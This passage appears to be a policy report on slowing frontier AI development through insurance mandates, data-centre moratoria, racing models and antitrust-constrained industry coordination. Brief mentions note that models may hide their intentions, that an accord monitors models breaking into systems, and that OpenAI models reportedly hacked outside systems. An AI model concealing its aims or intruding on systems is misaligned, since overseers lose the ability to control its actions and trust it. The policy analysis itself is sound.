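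Many insurers have been trying to avoid AI losses. Late in 2025, three large insurers asked for permission to exclude AI from their policies, and one objection to covering it was that it is "too much of a black box" (Wilkins, *Insurance Companies Are Terrified to Cover AI*). Standard exclusion clauses took effect in January 2026 (Insurance Business, *AI must be blocked until independently audited, says Anthropic chief*). By August, 2,369 records of generative AI exclusions were in force (Rosanes, 2026, *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy*). In November, *Why your clients probably aren’t covered for AI* (Lucas, 2026) described the exclusions spreading through general and professional liability policies.

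Most insurers, however, have not excluded AI. Their policies don't mention it, which could lead to disputes over claims (Rosanes, *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered*, 2026). Courts tend to read unclear wording in the customer's favour, so most small AI losses are probably still covered. Catastrophic losses are not covered, because existing policies almost always exclude war, nuclear harm and the failure of critical infrastructure.

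A few insurers sell policies specifically for AI. Munich Re has insured the performance of AI models since 2018, and underwriters at Lloyd's of London back policies against chatbot errors. Google has arranged AI cover for its cloud customers with Beazley, Chubb and Munich Re. These policies cover much smaller losses than those people hope to prevent by slowing frontier AI.

The leading developers have bought some insurance, but far less than they might need. In October 2025, *Insurers balk at paying out huge settlements for claims against AI firms* reported that OpenAI had cover of up to $300 million, though one person familiar with the policy put it much lower. Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon said the industry did not yet have enough capacity to cover model developers, and could not afford to pay out if one mistake caused many losses at once.

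Anthropic expected to pay part of a $1.5 billion copyright settlement from its own funds, according to Semafor. In an October 2026 filing, as it prepared to sell shares to the public, it warned investors that its insurance policies "may not provide sufficient coverage" for AI incidents (Zeballos-Roig, *Anthropic warns its insurance may not cover a 'catastrophic AI-related incident'*, 2026). It also warned that even the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophe (Nolan, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, 2026). Anthropic has also promised some customers uncapped compensation (Sellers, *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*, 2026).

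### Proposals to require cover

In 2023 the blogger Peter McCluskey took up the economist Robin Hanson's suggestion of "foom liability". "Foom" is slang for an AI system that becomes powerful very suddenly. McCluskey proposed requiring the most ambitious AI developers worldwide to insure against $10–100 billion in damages, and gave odds for what would happen if countries agreed to this.

| Outcome | McCluskey's odds | Effect |
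|---|---|---|
| Permanent ban | 5% | Insurers won't cover key research, and nobody can do it without cover |
| Leaky ban | 55% | One to five years of delay, but more reckless developers may gain ground |
| "Goldilocks" | 10% | A year or two of delay and more safety research |
| Oligopoly | 10% | Only a handful of large companies can afford cover |
| Full speed ahead | 20% | Companies pay the premiums, insure themselves or avoid the rule |

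In the "Goldilocks" case, insurers first ask more than $10 billion for a policy, sell one for $5 billion a year later, and sell several for $3 billion six months after that. The first three rows give a 70% chance of at least a year's delay, but McCluskey puts the chance of an important safety benefit at only 5%, partly because of who might use the extra time. These are one person's guesses, but they distinguish delay from safety more clearly than most proposals do.

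Trout (2024), in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, recommends copying the nuclear industry's liability and insurance rules. Developers would have strict but limited liability for catastrophes and near misses, nobody else would be liable, and insurance would be compulsory. In the 2025 article's more detailed version, only the few companies at the frontier would need insurance, with cover of about $2 billion or more, and policies could not exclude disasters such as biological attacks. Companies could not use a captive, which is a subsidiary that insures only its parent. Since ordinary insurers would probably refuse, the developers would form a mutual, an insurer that its customers own. If they failed to, the government would make the insurance industry create a joint pool.

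*Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* (Weil, 2026) proposes amending the FRONTIER Act so that insurers assess AI developers. The Act's July version relied on outside organisations that developers choose and pay, which Weil compares to the credit-rating agencies that were too lenient before the 2008 financial crisis. An insurer, by contrast, loses money if it approves a dangerous developer. Policies would run for a year and cover everything the developer does, but a new frontier training run would trigger a fresh assessment, so the insurer could slow development as well as release. Weil considers it "the system working" if a company has to slow down because it can't afford the premium.

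Compulsory insurance depends on liability law, as Weil and Arnold (2025) stressed in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*. If nobody can successfully sue a developer, its insurer has nothing to pay and no reason to charge much.

For larger losses, AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026) suggests catastrophe bonds. Investors earn interest but lose their money if a specified disaster happens. This would bring in money from outside the insurance industry, though investors would have to guess the same probabilities as insurers.

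### How limited liability got reactors built

In the 1950s, American utilities largely refused to build nuclear reactors because they could not get affordable insurance. Congress responded with the Price-Anderson Act of 1957. Reactor owners bought all the private insurance available, $60 million, and the government promised another $500 million. The act capped liability at the total of $560 million.

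Starting in 1975, Congress replaced the government's share with a pool. If an accident at one reactor costs more than its owner's insurance covers, the owners of every reactor must contribute. Each site now carries $500 million of insurance, and owners would contribute up to about $166 million per reactor, for a total of roughly $16 billion. Compensation for the 2011 Fukushima disaster in Japan has come to several times that.

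The duty to insure did not slow reactor construction, because it came with a limit on liability, and utilities would not build without that limit. The history of reactor permits shows that the industry's later delays had other causes.

The insurers seem to have judged the risk well. They formed a joint company, now called American Nuclear Insurers, which employs nuclear engineers, inspects plants and charges worse plants more. A 1981 study calculated that its premiums implied one serious accident in every 400 years of running a reactor, while the government's estimate was one in every 20,000. A 1992 review of actual incidents found the insurers' figure more accurate. This may reflect caution more than knowledge, since an insurer that adds a margin for ignorance will seem right whenever the official estimate is too low.

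### Tankers and rockets

After the *Exxon Valdez* spilled oil off Alaska in 1989, Congress passed the Oil Pollution Act of 1990. It normally limited the liability of a large tanker's owner to $1,200 per gross ton, or $120 million for a 100,000-ton ship, but removed the limit for gross negligence. Owners had to prove to the Coast Guard that they, or a guarantor, could pay up to the limit.

The mutuals that insured most of the world's tankers refused to act as guarantors, because victims could sue a guarantor directly. Shipping companies predicted that tankers would stop visiting American ports when the rule took effect in December 1994. Instead, new specialist companies sold the guarantees, and oil shipments continued. The new companies could do this partly because their risk had a known limit and because the mutuals still insured the owners against most spills.

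CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* describes how Iran's oil exports fell sharply when tankers lost their insurance, because they could not dock at most major ports without it. The European Union had also stopped buying Iranian oil, so insurance explains only part of the fall. Unlike in 1994, sanctions kept most new insurers from offering cover.

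American rocket companies must also insure against harm to the public. The Federal Aviation Administration estimates the largest loss that has at least a 1 in 10 million chance, and the company buys cover for that amount, up to $500 million. The government has promised to pay a few billion dollars above that if Congress provides the money, but has never had to do so. American companies now launch more than a hundred rockets a year, so the requirement has not prevented rapid growth. Weil points out that insurers covered satellite launches before they had any record of losses. They could still estimate the possible losses, though, because a satellite has a known price and engineers can calculate where a failed rocket might fall.

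### Do insurers make their customers safer?

The law professors Omri Ben-Shahar and Kyle Logue argued in 2012 that insurers can do much of a regulator's work, because they estimate harm before selling a policy, decide which precautions are worthwhile, and investigate accidents. In 2022, Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz replied that insurers often fail to do this. An insurer that pays to make a customer safer may lose that customer to a cheaper rival, which then benefits from the improvement. Insurers also underprice risks to win business, and sometimes help customers avoid blame without making them safer.

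Fire insurance shows why the first view can be right. According to a blog post from the Institute for Law & AI, a fire-resistant house also protects its neighbours. One homeowner has little reason to pay for that added protection, but an insurer that covers the whole street has a reason to. In 1894 fire insurers backed the laboratory that became Underwriters Laboratories, which still tests electrical products.

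Cyber insurance is a closer comparison with AI, and its record is weaker. Insurers have usually made money from it. In 2017 they paid out 32% of premiums, even though a single attack, NotPetya, cost them about $3 billion. They paid out far more in 2020 and 2021 and quickly raised prices. But most of their policies have low limits or exclude catastrophes, so the profits show that insurers protected themselves but don't show that they made their customers safer.

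Some cyber insurers required customers to add a second login step besides a password. But according to another post from the Institute for Law & AI, insurers knew little about how often attacks happened, because companies mostly did not have to report them. Judging a company's security can also require intrusive access to its systems, according to Econofact. An AI insurer would need that kind of access too.

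Trout, who works for a company that insures AI, concludes that insurers do best when they specialise in one industry and face little competition. Abraham and Schwarcz also accept that specialists can reduce losses. The best example is American Nuclear Insurers, whose ratings of plants tend to agree with the government regulator's. This suggests that its inspectors find real faults, but it isn't evidence that they find faults the regulator would have missed.

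Frontier AI has few developers, so one insurer could cover most of them. Checking whether their precautions work is much harder. An insurer can confirm that a reactor has a working backup pump, but even developers can't yet confirm that a model is not hiding its intentions. On present evidence, Abraham and Schwarcz's doubts fit frontier AI better, at least for the largest risks. Ben-Shahar and Logue's case is more convincing for ordinary security, such as keeping test agents off the internet.

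### Brake or subsidy?

The premium alone would probably slow a leading developer very little. If the premium were 10% of the maximum payout, Trout's $2 billion of cover would cost $200 million a year. That is about 6% of yearly AI spending for a company that only just met the July FRONTIER Act's top spending condition of $10 billion over three years. If the company cut research compute by 6% to pay the premium, research would slow by 3% under Gan's square-root rule, or about 0.4 ECI points a year.

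An insurer's refusal could have a much larger effect. If a company needed cover to continue development and spent three months looking for an insurer, it could lose up to 3.5 points. But Trout thinks that halting AI for lack of insurance would be a "pyrrhic victory", and the proposed mutual or joint pool is meant to prevent that. Allowing captives would also remove the brake, because the largest companies could then approve their own cover.

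A limit on liability can turn compulsory insurance into a subsidy for the developer. Suppose a developer's models have a 1% chance each year of causing a $1 billion accident and a 0.1% chance of causing a $100 billion one. The expected harm is $10 million plus $100 million, or $110 million a year. If the law limits liability to $2 billion, the developer's expected damages fall to $12 million a year, and the public bears the other $98 million.

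Whether a developer gains from the limit depends on its assets. A company with more than $100 billion would otherwise face the full $110 million a year in expected damages, so the limit saves it $98 million. A start-up with $1 billion could never pay more than that for either accident, so its expected damages are $11 million a year even without the limit. Compulsory cover up to the same limit acts as a slight brake on the start-up.

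## Does the work move when one place restricts it?

Restricted work sometimes moves, but it can also wait, shrink or continue at home in another form. Singapore's halt on new data centres helped start a building boom in Malaysia. A US limit on stem cell funding cut American output by more than half relative to other countries, until elite American universities led a recovery. Europe's halt on genetically modified crops drove research abroad for much longer.

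### Why a building ban acts slowly

Data centres supply AI chips with electricity and cooling. One of Nvidia's B200 chips, with its share of the servers, network and cooling, needs roughly 2 kilowatts. A site with 1 gigawatt (GW) of power, about the output of a large nuclear reactor, can therefore run around 500,000 of them. The developer of such a site needs land, environmental permits and a grid connection, which can take years to get. Some developers install gas turbines to avoid the wait, but those usually need an air-quality permit.

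A ban on new data centres leaves existing chips running, and builders can normally finish the sites they have started. Owners can also refit old sites with newer chips. Nvidia's B200 does about 1.6 times as much arithmetic per watt as its H200, so replacing H200s with B200s increases a site's computing by about 60% without any new power supply.

A ban also has little effect while some other input, such as chips, is scarcer than data centres. *Datacenters 2027* (Eliahou Ontiveros, Knuhtsen and Patel, 2026) counts 60 GW of data centres under construction and suggests that chips could become the scarcer input. If they do, some finished data centres will stand partly empty, and delaying a few others won't slow AI developers.

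### Singapore's halt and Johor's boom

Singapore added about 150 megawatts (MW) of data centre capacity a year between 2015 and 2020, according to iTnews Asia's *Singapore's new data centre rules may not fulfil local demand*. In 2019 the government stopped approving new sites because of their demand for power and water. It did not pass a law or announce the halt. According to BeBeez, companies found out when they could no longer get permits, and the government acknowledged the halt only in late 2020.

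Singapore's data centre capacity kept growing for a while after the halt began. JLL, a property company, lists three large data centres that opened in 2021 and a Google site that opened in 2022, all approved before the halt. Rajah & Tann's *Building Green Data Centres* (2022) puts capacity at about 1,000 MW in 2021, and The Edge Singapore later reported 1,400 MW, though the two figures may not count the same things. When the government lifted the halt in 2022, it allowed only 60 MW of new capacity a year at first (MET Property's *Johor Emerges as Data Centre Hotspot as Singapore Hits Capacity Wall*).

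Developers turned to Johor, the Malaysian state just across the border, which had land, cheaper power and cable links to Singapore. Johor had 10 MW at the start of 2021, according to w.media's *Johor*. The research firm DC Byte (2024) put the total at over 1,500 MW by February 2024, but it included sites that were under construction or in early planning.

Displacement from Singapore can explain only part of this. If Singapore had kept adding 150 MW a year, it would have approved about 450 MW more during the three years of the halt, and perhaps another 150 MW by early 2024. Even if all 600 MW had moved to Johor, that would be only 40% of the total there. Demand for AI was rising everywhere by then, and Chinese companies were renting chips in Southeast Asia that they could not buy at home.

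### Dublin and Amsterdam

From late 2021, Ireland's grid operator effectively stopped offering data centres new connections around Dublin, but companies with existing contracts kept building and filling their sites. Data centres used about 4,000 gigawatt-hours of electricity in 2021 and 7,000 in 2024, according to Ireland's Central Statistics Office, so their average demand rose from roughly 460 MW to 790 MW. Yearly growth slowed, though, from about 32% in 2021 to 10% in 2024.

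Amsterdam stopped approving data centres for a year in 2019, then allowed up to about 670 MW of growth by 2030. In 2022 the Dutch government barred the largest data centres everywhere except two areas in the north.

These limits may have delayed building less than the totals suggest, because both cities were short of grid capacity and some of the projects would have waited for power anyway. Korolov (2026), in *Data center energy constraints and moratoriums are mounting*, reports that power shortages and other constraints are delaying more projects worldwide than moratoria are.

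### American moratoria in 2026

By October 2026, American cities and counties had passed more than 300 data centre moratoria (Davis and Olson (2026), in *The $10 trillion AI buildout so far isn't stopping*). Local governments passed 173 in June alone, compared with eight in June 2025. On 14 July New York became the first state to impose one, when its governor paused some environmental permits for the largest data centres. A similar ban in Maine had failed by one vote (Zafar (2026), in *Hochul's Data Center Moratorium Lands as $130 Billion in Projects Stalled Nationwide*).

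Most of these measures respond to worries about electricity bills, water and local consent, not about the pace of AI. In March, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez proposed a national moratorium that would last until certain conditions were met. *Resolved*, a briefing for debaters, compares it to California's ban on new nuclear plants, which has lasted for decades because the federal government still has no permanent site for the waste. The AI Now Institute's *Enact a Federal Moratorium on New Data Centers* supports a national halt that would let states and towns keep stricter rules.

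Estimates of the effect depend heavily on what they count.

| What the estimate counts | Amount |
|---|---|
| Value of projects stalled in a single quarter (Zafar) | $130 billion |
| Planned capacity in areas with local moratoria | About 21 GW |
| Part of that capacity likely to face delay | About 2.3 GW |
| New US capacity expected in 2027 | 38 GW |

The last three figures come from the research firm SemiAnalysis, as reported in Tom's Hardware's *300-plus local data center bans have only delayed just three US projects*. The firm checked individual projects and found that most moratoria did not apply to the project's site, did not cover the permit it needed, or did not overlap with its timetable. Barkin, Ma and Knuhtsen (2026), in *The Datacenter Backlash Goes Bipartisan*, explain that many projects already had legal protection, or would not need the paused approval until the pause had ended.

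SemiAnalysis sells forecasts of this building boom, but its method is better than adding up announcements, since developers never build many of the projects they announce. In June it rejected a popular claim that half of the US capacity due in 2026 faced delay or cancellation. It had changed its own forecast for the largest cloud companies' data centres by only 1% over the previous six months, according to Huxiu's *美国数据中心建设放缓恐慌被指误判* (2026).

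If all 2.3 GW would otherwise have opened in 2027, the moratoria would cut that year's new capacity by 6%. A 6% cut in all research compute would slow research by 3% under Gan's square-root rule, and the actual cut in compute would be smaller because existing data centres keep running. One developer can still lose a lot of time. Huxiu reports that permit problems delayed a New Mexico site for Oracle, part of a $165 billion project, from 2026 to 2029.

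### The Texas freeze

The estimate of 2.3 GW leaves out a permit freeze in Texas, where SemiAnalysis expects developers to add nearly 30% of the new US capacity in 2028. In August Governor Greg Abbott ordered an audit of projects waiting for grid connections, which delayed them by months. On 21 September he extended the pause to environmental permits (Cobler 2026, *Texas pauses environmental permit approval for data centers*), which also held up developers who planned to generate their own power.

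State regulators did not completely stop permitting data centers. Two campaign groups identified 35 permitting actions in the weeks after the governor's order (Baddour, 2026, *Texas Continued Permitting Data Centers After Abbott’s Pause, Report Finds*). The agency replied that it was complying with the order (Foxhall, 2026, *Watchdog group criticizes TCEQ for advancing data center permits*). By 18 November it had resumed its reviews (Scripps News, 2026, *Texas regulators are resuming environmental permits for data centers*), so the freeze on environmental permits lasted about eight weeks.

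A longer freeze would mostly affect 2028. Barkin and colleagues expect the United States to add 62 GW that year, and builders have not started on most of it. About three-quarters of the capacity due in 2027 in the 20 leading states is already under construction, so a national ban passed in early 2027 might take a year or more to noticeably reduce the supply of compute.

### Did American companies build elsewhere?

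Truth on the Market's *The Data Center Chessboard Has No Pause Button* (2026) argues that a ban leaves demand for computing unchanged, so the data centre "simply goes elsewhere" and takes its investment and tax revenue with it. Companies do have other places to build. ACEC's *Pausing Progress* lists a $6 billion campus in Arkansas and a Meta site in Louisiana that could reach 5 GW. Blackridge Research's *How Data Center Moratoriums Are Reshaping Global Site Selection* describes operators moving billions of dollars to places they would not have considered five years ago.

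None of these accounts traces a blocked project to a replacement. Since the moratoria have delayed so little capacity, the boom elsewhere may be mostly growth that would have happened anyway. Johor's boom is better evidence of displacement because it began soon after a nearly complete halt in neighboring Singapore.

### Stem cells after 2001

In August 2001 President George W. Bush limited federal funding for research on human embryonic stem cells to existing cell lines. Scientists could still create and study new lines with private money. *Growing Stem Cells* (Furman, Murray and Stern, 2012) measured the policy's effect on American research by counting papers that cited 16 important early articles in the field.

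The US share of science was already shrinking, so the researchers needed a comparison field and chose RNA interference, a way of switching off genes. Like the restricted stem cell research, it was an exciting field that Americans had pioneered in 1998, and scientists could not easily switch between the two. The researchers rejected other kinds of stem cell research as the main comparison because scientists blocked from one kind could move to another.

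The calculation amounts to this:

effect = (US growth ÷ foreign growth in stem cell papers) ÷ (US growth ÷ foreign growth in RNA papers)

Suppose American stem cell papers grow by a factor of 1.2 while foreign ones triple. Dividing American growth by foreign growth gives 0.4. If American RNA papers double while foreign ones grow by a factor of 2.5, the same division gives 0.8. Since 0.4 is half of 0.8, American stem cell output is half of what the comparison with RNA predicts.

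The shortfall was about 51% in 2001, 59% in 2002–03 and 29% in 2004–07. Furman and colleagues found that it was no longer statistically significant by 2007.

The top 25 universities recovered almost completely, while others lost more and recovered only partly. Harvard, for example, opened a stem cell institute in 2004 that had raised about $50 million from donors by 2006. Harvard kept this work physically separate from federally funded research. Foreign partners also helped. Papers by American authors alone fell most, while papers with both American and foreign authors fell in 2001 but not later.

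The funding rule may not explain the whole decline. A paper takes six months to a year to appear, so a policy announced in August can hardly explain most of the fall in 2001. Furman and colleagues suggest that scientists had become wary after Bush's election, before they knew what the policy would be. The study also compares the United States with other countries, so it cannot distinguish American work that never happened from work that foreign laboratories did instead.

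### Genetically modified crops in Europe

The European Union approved 18 genetically modified organisms, mostly crops, between 1991 and October 1998. Several member states then blocked further approvals, and the next approval came in May 2004, for imports of a type of sweetcorn.

The halt applied to commercial approvals, and companies could still apply to run field trials. But they had little reason to test crops they might never sell in Europe. In 2003 the European Commission's Joint Research Centre reported that applications for field trials had fallen by 76% since 1998. It also found that 61% of the private companies in its survey had cancelled projects.

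Some of this research moved to the United States. Syngenta transferred its work on modified crops from England to North Carolina in 2004, and BASF moved the headquarters of its plant science business from Germany to the same state in 2012. Farmers elsewhere kept planting modified crops, and the worldwide area grew from about 28 million hectares in 1998 to 81 million in 2004, according to ISAAA, a group that promotes the crops.

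Europe's resistance also slowed some work abroad. In 2004 Monsanto shelved a genetically modified wheat in North America, partly because farmers there feared that buyers in Europe and Japan would refuse their grain. Europe had no similar effect on soybeans because it kept importing modified ones for animal feed.

### Land, companies and customers

AI training should be easier to move than most of this work. A bank may want a data centre close to its customers, but researchers can control a training run from another continent. The equipment is harder to move, because chips are expensive, scarce and subject to export controls. However, the November licensing rule for chip exports to Malaysia exempts American companies, so they can still build in Johor.

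A moratorium restricts building in one place, so a company can avoid it by building elsewhere. A cap on capability research could apply to an American company wherever its chips are. A licence to sell in the United States could bind foreign companies too, as the FDA's rules on medicines do. European grain buyers had some of the same influence over Monsanto. Moving a data centre to Malaysia would not exempt a company from either rule, though its researchers could still leave for an employer the rule doesn't cover.

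Companies also find it harder to move work elsewhere as other places copy a rule. By August 2026, legislators in at least 15 states had introduced data centre moratoria, according to McGuireWoods' *State and Federal Legislative Wave Reshaping Data Center Industry* (2026). But Aton (2026), in *Coming to a county near you*, found most governors and state lawmakers hesitant to follow New York. Oregon went furthest, freezing air and water permits until July 2027, but a company turned away from one state can still choose among dozens of others.

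### Would American restraint hand China the lead?

American AI companies are unlikely to move to China, where they could not legally send their best chips. The more serious worry is that Chinese companies would keep improving while American ones slowed down. The AI Futures Project puts the American lead at four to eight months, but estimates that China would need about a year to catch up even if American companies stopped, because it relies on American models and methods.

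A simple formula shows what this implies for a slowdown:

months to catch up = lead ÷ (h × (1 − p))

Here h is the share of China's progress that does not depend on American progress, and p is the American pace as a fraction of normal. The formula assumes that both countries normally advance at the same rate. With a six-month lead, it gives these results:

| Share of China's progress that is homegrown | US stops | US at half pace | US 10% slower |
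|---|---|---|---|
| All | 6 months | 1 year | 5 years |
| Half | 1 year | 2 years | 10 years |
| A quarter | 2 years | 4 years | 20 years |

The AI Futures Project's estimate of a year matches the middle row. Even if China needed no American help, a 10% slowdown would take five years to erase the lead, so the danger depends heavily on how strict the limit is.

The formula probably gives the United States too much time at the start. Chinese companies could keep learning from American models already on sale, and a limit that moved compute from research to serving customers might make those models easier to query. China might also respond to an American slowdown by spending more on its own research.

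The AI Futures Project adds that China might adopt similar limits for its own safety, and that American companies could speed up again if China came close to taking the lead. Speeding up again would work only if Washington noticed in time, which is doubtful if the best Chinese models are secret. The group also argues that a slowdown could lengthen the American lead if companies used the time to improve security. At present, a rival government might steal a powerful American model soon after training ends.

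How easily the United States could speed up again would depend on what it had restricted. American stem cell research recovered within about six years because universities kept their scientists and found other money. In European crop research, companies closed programmes and moved staff, which left less to rebuild from. AI companies would keep their chips, employees and customers under a temporary cap on research compute, but a long national ban on data centres would leave them short of compute for years after it ended.

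## Can AI companies slow down together without a law?

Frontier companies have so far agreed on safety checks but not on slowing down. A company that slows down alone falls behind its rivals, and an agreement to slow down together could break American antitrust law. In 1969, the US government sued carmakers over an agreement to hold back pollution controls. By contrast, biologists who agreed to defer some genetic experiments in 1974 helped shape the federal rules that followed.

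### Why each company keeps racing

Gan models AI development as a contest between three equal companies. A company that arrives earlier is more likely to win a large commercial prize, but a catastrophe caused by any of the three destroys what all of them have at stake. Delay allows more safety research before each new capability, but a company that delays alone reduces only its own third of the danger.

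Suppose a month's delay by all three companies would raise the chance of avoiding catastrophe by 6%, for example from 50% to 53%. With Gan's values, waiting a month costs a company 0.25% of its expected payoff, and falling a month behind both rivals costs another 2.5%. Its payoff then changes roughly like this:

| | Both rivals keep going | Both rivals delay a month |
|---|---|---|
| The company keeps going | 0 | +6.5% |
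| The company delays a month | −0.75% | +5.75% |

The company faces what economists call a prisoner's dilemma. It does better by not delaying, whatever its rivals do. But if all three companies reason this way, they gain nothing, whereas each would gain 5.75% if they all delayed.

In general, a company will delay by itself only if

V ≥ N × r + κ × (N − 1) × π

V is the percentage benefit of a month's delay by everyone, which was 6% in the example. N is the number of companies, r is the monthly cost of waiting, κ is how much a month's head start improves a company's odds of winning, and π is the prize's share of everything at stake. With three companies, each would slow down without a rule only if V exceeded 3 × 0.25% + 7.5% × 2 × 0.5, or about 8.3%. A rule that binds everyone benefits them once V exceeds 0.25%. If V is between 0.25% and 8.3%, every company would welcome a rule but wouldn't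 slow down without one. A fourth company would raise the upper figure to 10.6%.

### Eighteen months or 69

Like Gan's arrival formula for research caps, the model covers the period until AI surpasses human scientists in every field. The table gives Gan's results, with some finishing times calculated from the arrival formula.

| Scenario | Compute used for capability research | Months to finish | Chance of catastrophe |
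|---|---|---|---|
| All three race | 50% | 18 | 75% |
| One company cuts to 10% | 10%, rivals 46% | 28, rivals 18.5 | 68% |
| A rule limits all three to 10% | 10% | 28 | 52% |
| Best common rule with at most a year's delay | 7.7% | 30 | 47% |
| Best common rule | 0.06% | 69 | 6% |

The scenario behind the 69-month result is close to a pause, because companies would stop nearly all capability research and rely on growth in compute. The rule with at most a year's delay is a better guide to what pacing might achieve.

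If one company alone cut to 10%, it would achieve 30% of the risk reduction that the same limit would bring if it bound every company. That is only slightly less than the company's one-third share of the industry. But the company would finish nearly ten months behind, and its chance of winning the prize would fall from 33% to about 19%. If it cut to 0.06%, the risk would fall to 57%, but its chance of winning would be around 1%.

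These numbers depend on assumptions that nobody has tested. The 18 months and the 75% both come from the AI Futures Project's worked example. Gan also assumed that racing companies spend half their compute on capability research, then chose κ to produce that result, so the model does not predict how fast companies race. The model leaves out foreign rivals and the revenue from serving customers, and in it the danger ends when the period does.

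If the chance of catastrophe at full speed were 25%, a common rule would cut it to 3.8%, and the gap between racing and coordination would be much smaller. If the full-speed chance were below about 12%, no value of κ would make companies race as fast as Gan assumed. Surveys of AI researchers give median estimates of 5–10%, though not specifically for development at full speed. The exact figures are therefore weak evidence, but the dilemma requires only that a company gains from being ahead and bears just part of the danger it creates.

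In the model, companies would also slow down if each published all its capability findings immediately, because none could then get ahead. Real companies would publish late or withhold some findings, and Chinese developers would read whatever was published.

### Amodei's plan and the replies

Amodei's September essay set out three steps:

1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators the access its own employees have. Anthropic promised to do this whatever its rivals did.
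2. Frontier companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress, with government support where the law is an obstacle.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

Only the second and third steps would change the incentive to race, but the firmest promise from a rival concerned the first. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed on the need to pace frontier development and promised to match Anthropic on evaluators. Elon Musk, who runs xAI, wrote only "Dario is right", according to *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down* (Constantin, 2026). Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind approved of the plan's direction but thought parts of it needed another look. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, supported independent evaluators but objected to a few companies controlling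 AI. White (2026) reports in *AI leaders support call to slow pace of frontier development* that China's foreign ministry accused American companies of "fearmongering" and that China has no plans to slow down.

### Evaluators with desks and badges

In October, Anthropic announced that six employees of the evaluator METR had started work inside the company. They get desks, badges and company laptops, and can publish what they find. Anthropic can require narrow redactions but cannot veto a report. In November, OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope, and OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

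An agreement among AI companies to slow down would probably need evaluators, although monitoring alone does not slow a company. Even if every company complied at first, each would still gain from a secret advance and would suspect its rivals of making one. Evaluators who can see training runs and internal models could detect such an advance much sooner than outsiders could.

Dave Karpf doubts that evaluators can stay independent. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026), he points out that the precedent Amodei cites, supervisors who work inside banks, depends on the government requiring banks to admit them. He also argues that evaluators who earn a fraction of what the engineers beside them earn will eventually apply for jobs at the company, but if the AI industry pays them equally well, they depend on its money. Karpf compares this to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that failed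 to stop the fraud at its client Enron.

Karpf believes Amodei is sincere, but notes that the proposals all benefit Anthropic, which was leading the race and preparing to sell shares. He wants public regulators to set the rules, and cites former Federal Trade Commission (FTC) head Lina Khan's point that the agency could enforce existing law more aggressively. His objection to the evaluators is strongest when a report threatens a major launch, because a company that can end the arrangement whenever it likes is most likely to do so then.

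### What the White House Accord leaves out

On 29 September, President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes its four layers of control:

- Each company monitors its models' capabilities and behaviour during training and use, including whether they break into systems they should not.
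- An internal team checks that this monitoring works and that the company fixes any problems.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator checks it too.
- An independent committee of the board receives the reports and oversees the repairs.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards. The accord has no penalties, does not require companies to publish the audit results, and does not limit how fast they may develop AI. Trump called it "morally binding". According to Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Amodei told reporters it was only "a start", while Trump's AI adviser, David Sacks, welcomed it as the companies "accepting responsibility". On the day of the signing, the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. That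 report weakens the case for self-policing, though the accord's board committees are supposed to hear such warnings.

Gan concludes that the accord will not slow the race, because each company can still put as much compute as it likes into capability research. The accord could make development safer. But if audits made safety research more productive, companies in the model would respond by racing faster, which would cancel 26–34% of the gain.

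No signatory has publicly accepted a limit on its speed that anyone else could enforce. Anthropic has come closest, with its 14-day wait between models and its postponement of pretraining, but it chose both measures itself and can drop them. OpenAI paused training in the summer and later shelved a model, both because of specific safety problems, but it has not committed to any rate of progress. Nvidia sells chips to the others, so a slowdown might reduce its sales.

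### When restraint looks like a cartel

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, bans agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts condemn some agreements, such as price-fixing, without asking whether they did any good. They judge most others by weighing the harm to competition against the benefits.

An agreement between AI companies to slow down may break antitrust law even if its motive is safety. An American society of engineers once barred its members from competing on price, arguing that cheap work would endanger the public. The Supreme Court rejected that defence in 1978, holding that competitors cannot justify an agreement by arguing that competition itself is dangerous. An agreement to share test methods would be much easier to defend than one to delay better models.

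On 18 September 2026, four subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, Musk's AI company. They allege that the companies agreed to slow down, which would make paid subscriptions less valuable. They want a court order and triple damages on behalf of subscribers nationwide. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that the complaint relies almost entirely on public statements, starting with Amodei's essay and the replies to it. The plaintiffs cite the talk of a waiver as evidence that the companies knew they were taking a legal risk.

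The subscribers accept that each company may slow down on its own, and that the companies may ask Congress for rules or an exemption. They object only to what the complaint calls "collective restraint" (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*).

Praise for a rival's essay is weak evidence of a deal. The complaint also cites stronger evidence, a statement by OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks, but that doesn't show that they discussed speed. Subscribers would also struggle to prove that they lost anything, because two months after the alleged agreement, the best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index was about six points above its earlier trend.

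Amodei asked the government for a narrow waiver covering "certain kinds of safety conversations". Altman replied that OpenAI did not need to wait for one. Companies still asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption that would let them slow down together, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Some senators tried to add an antitrust exemption to the annual defence bill (Gold 2026, *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*). Senator Josh Hawley said there was "no world" in which he would agree to one.

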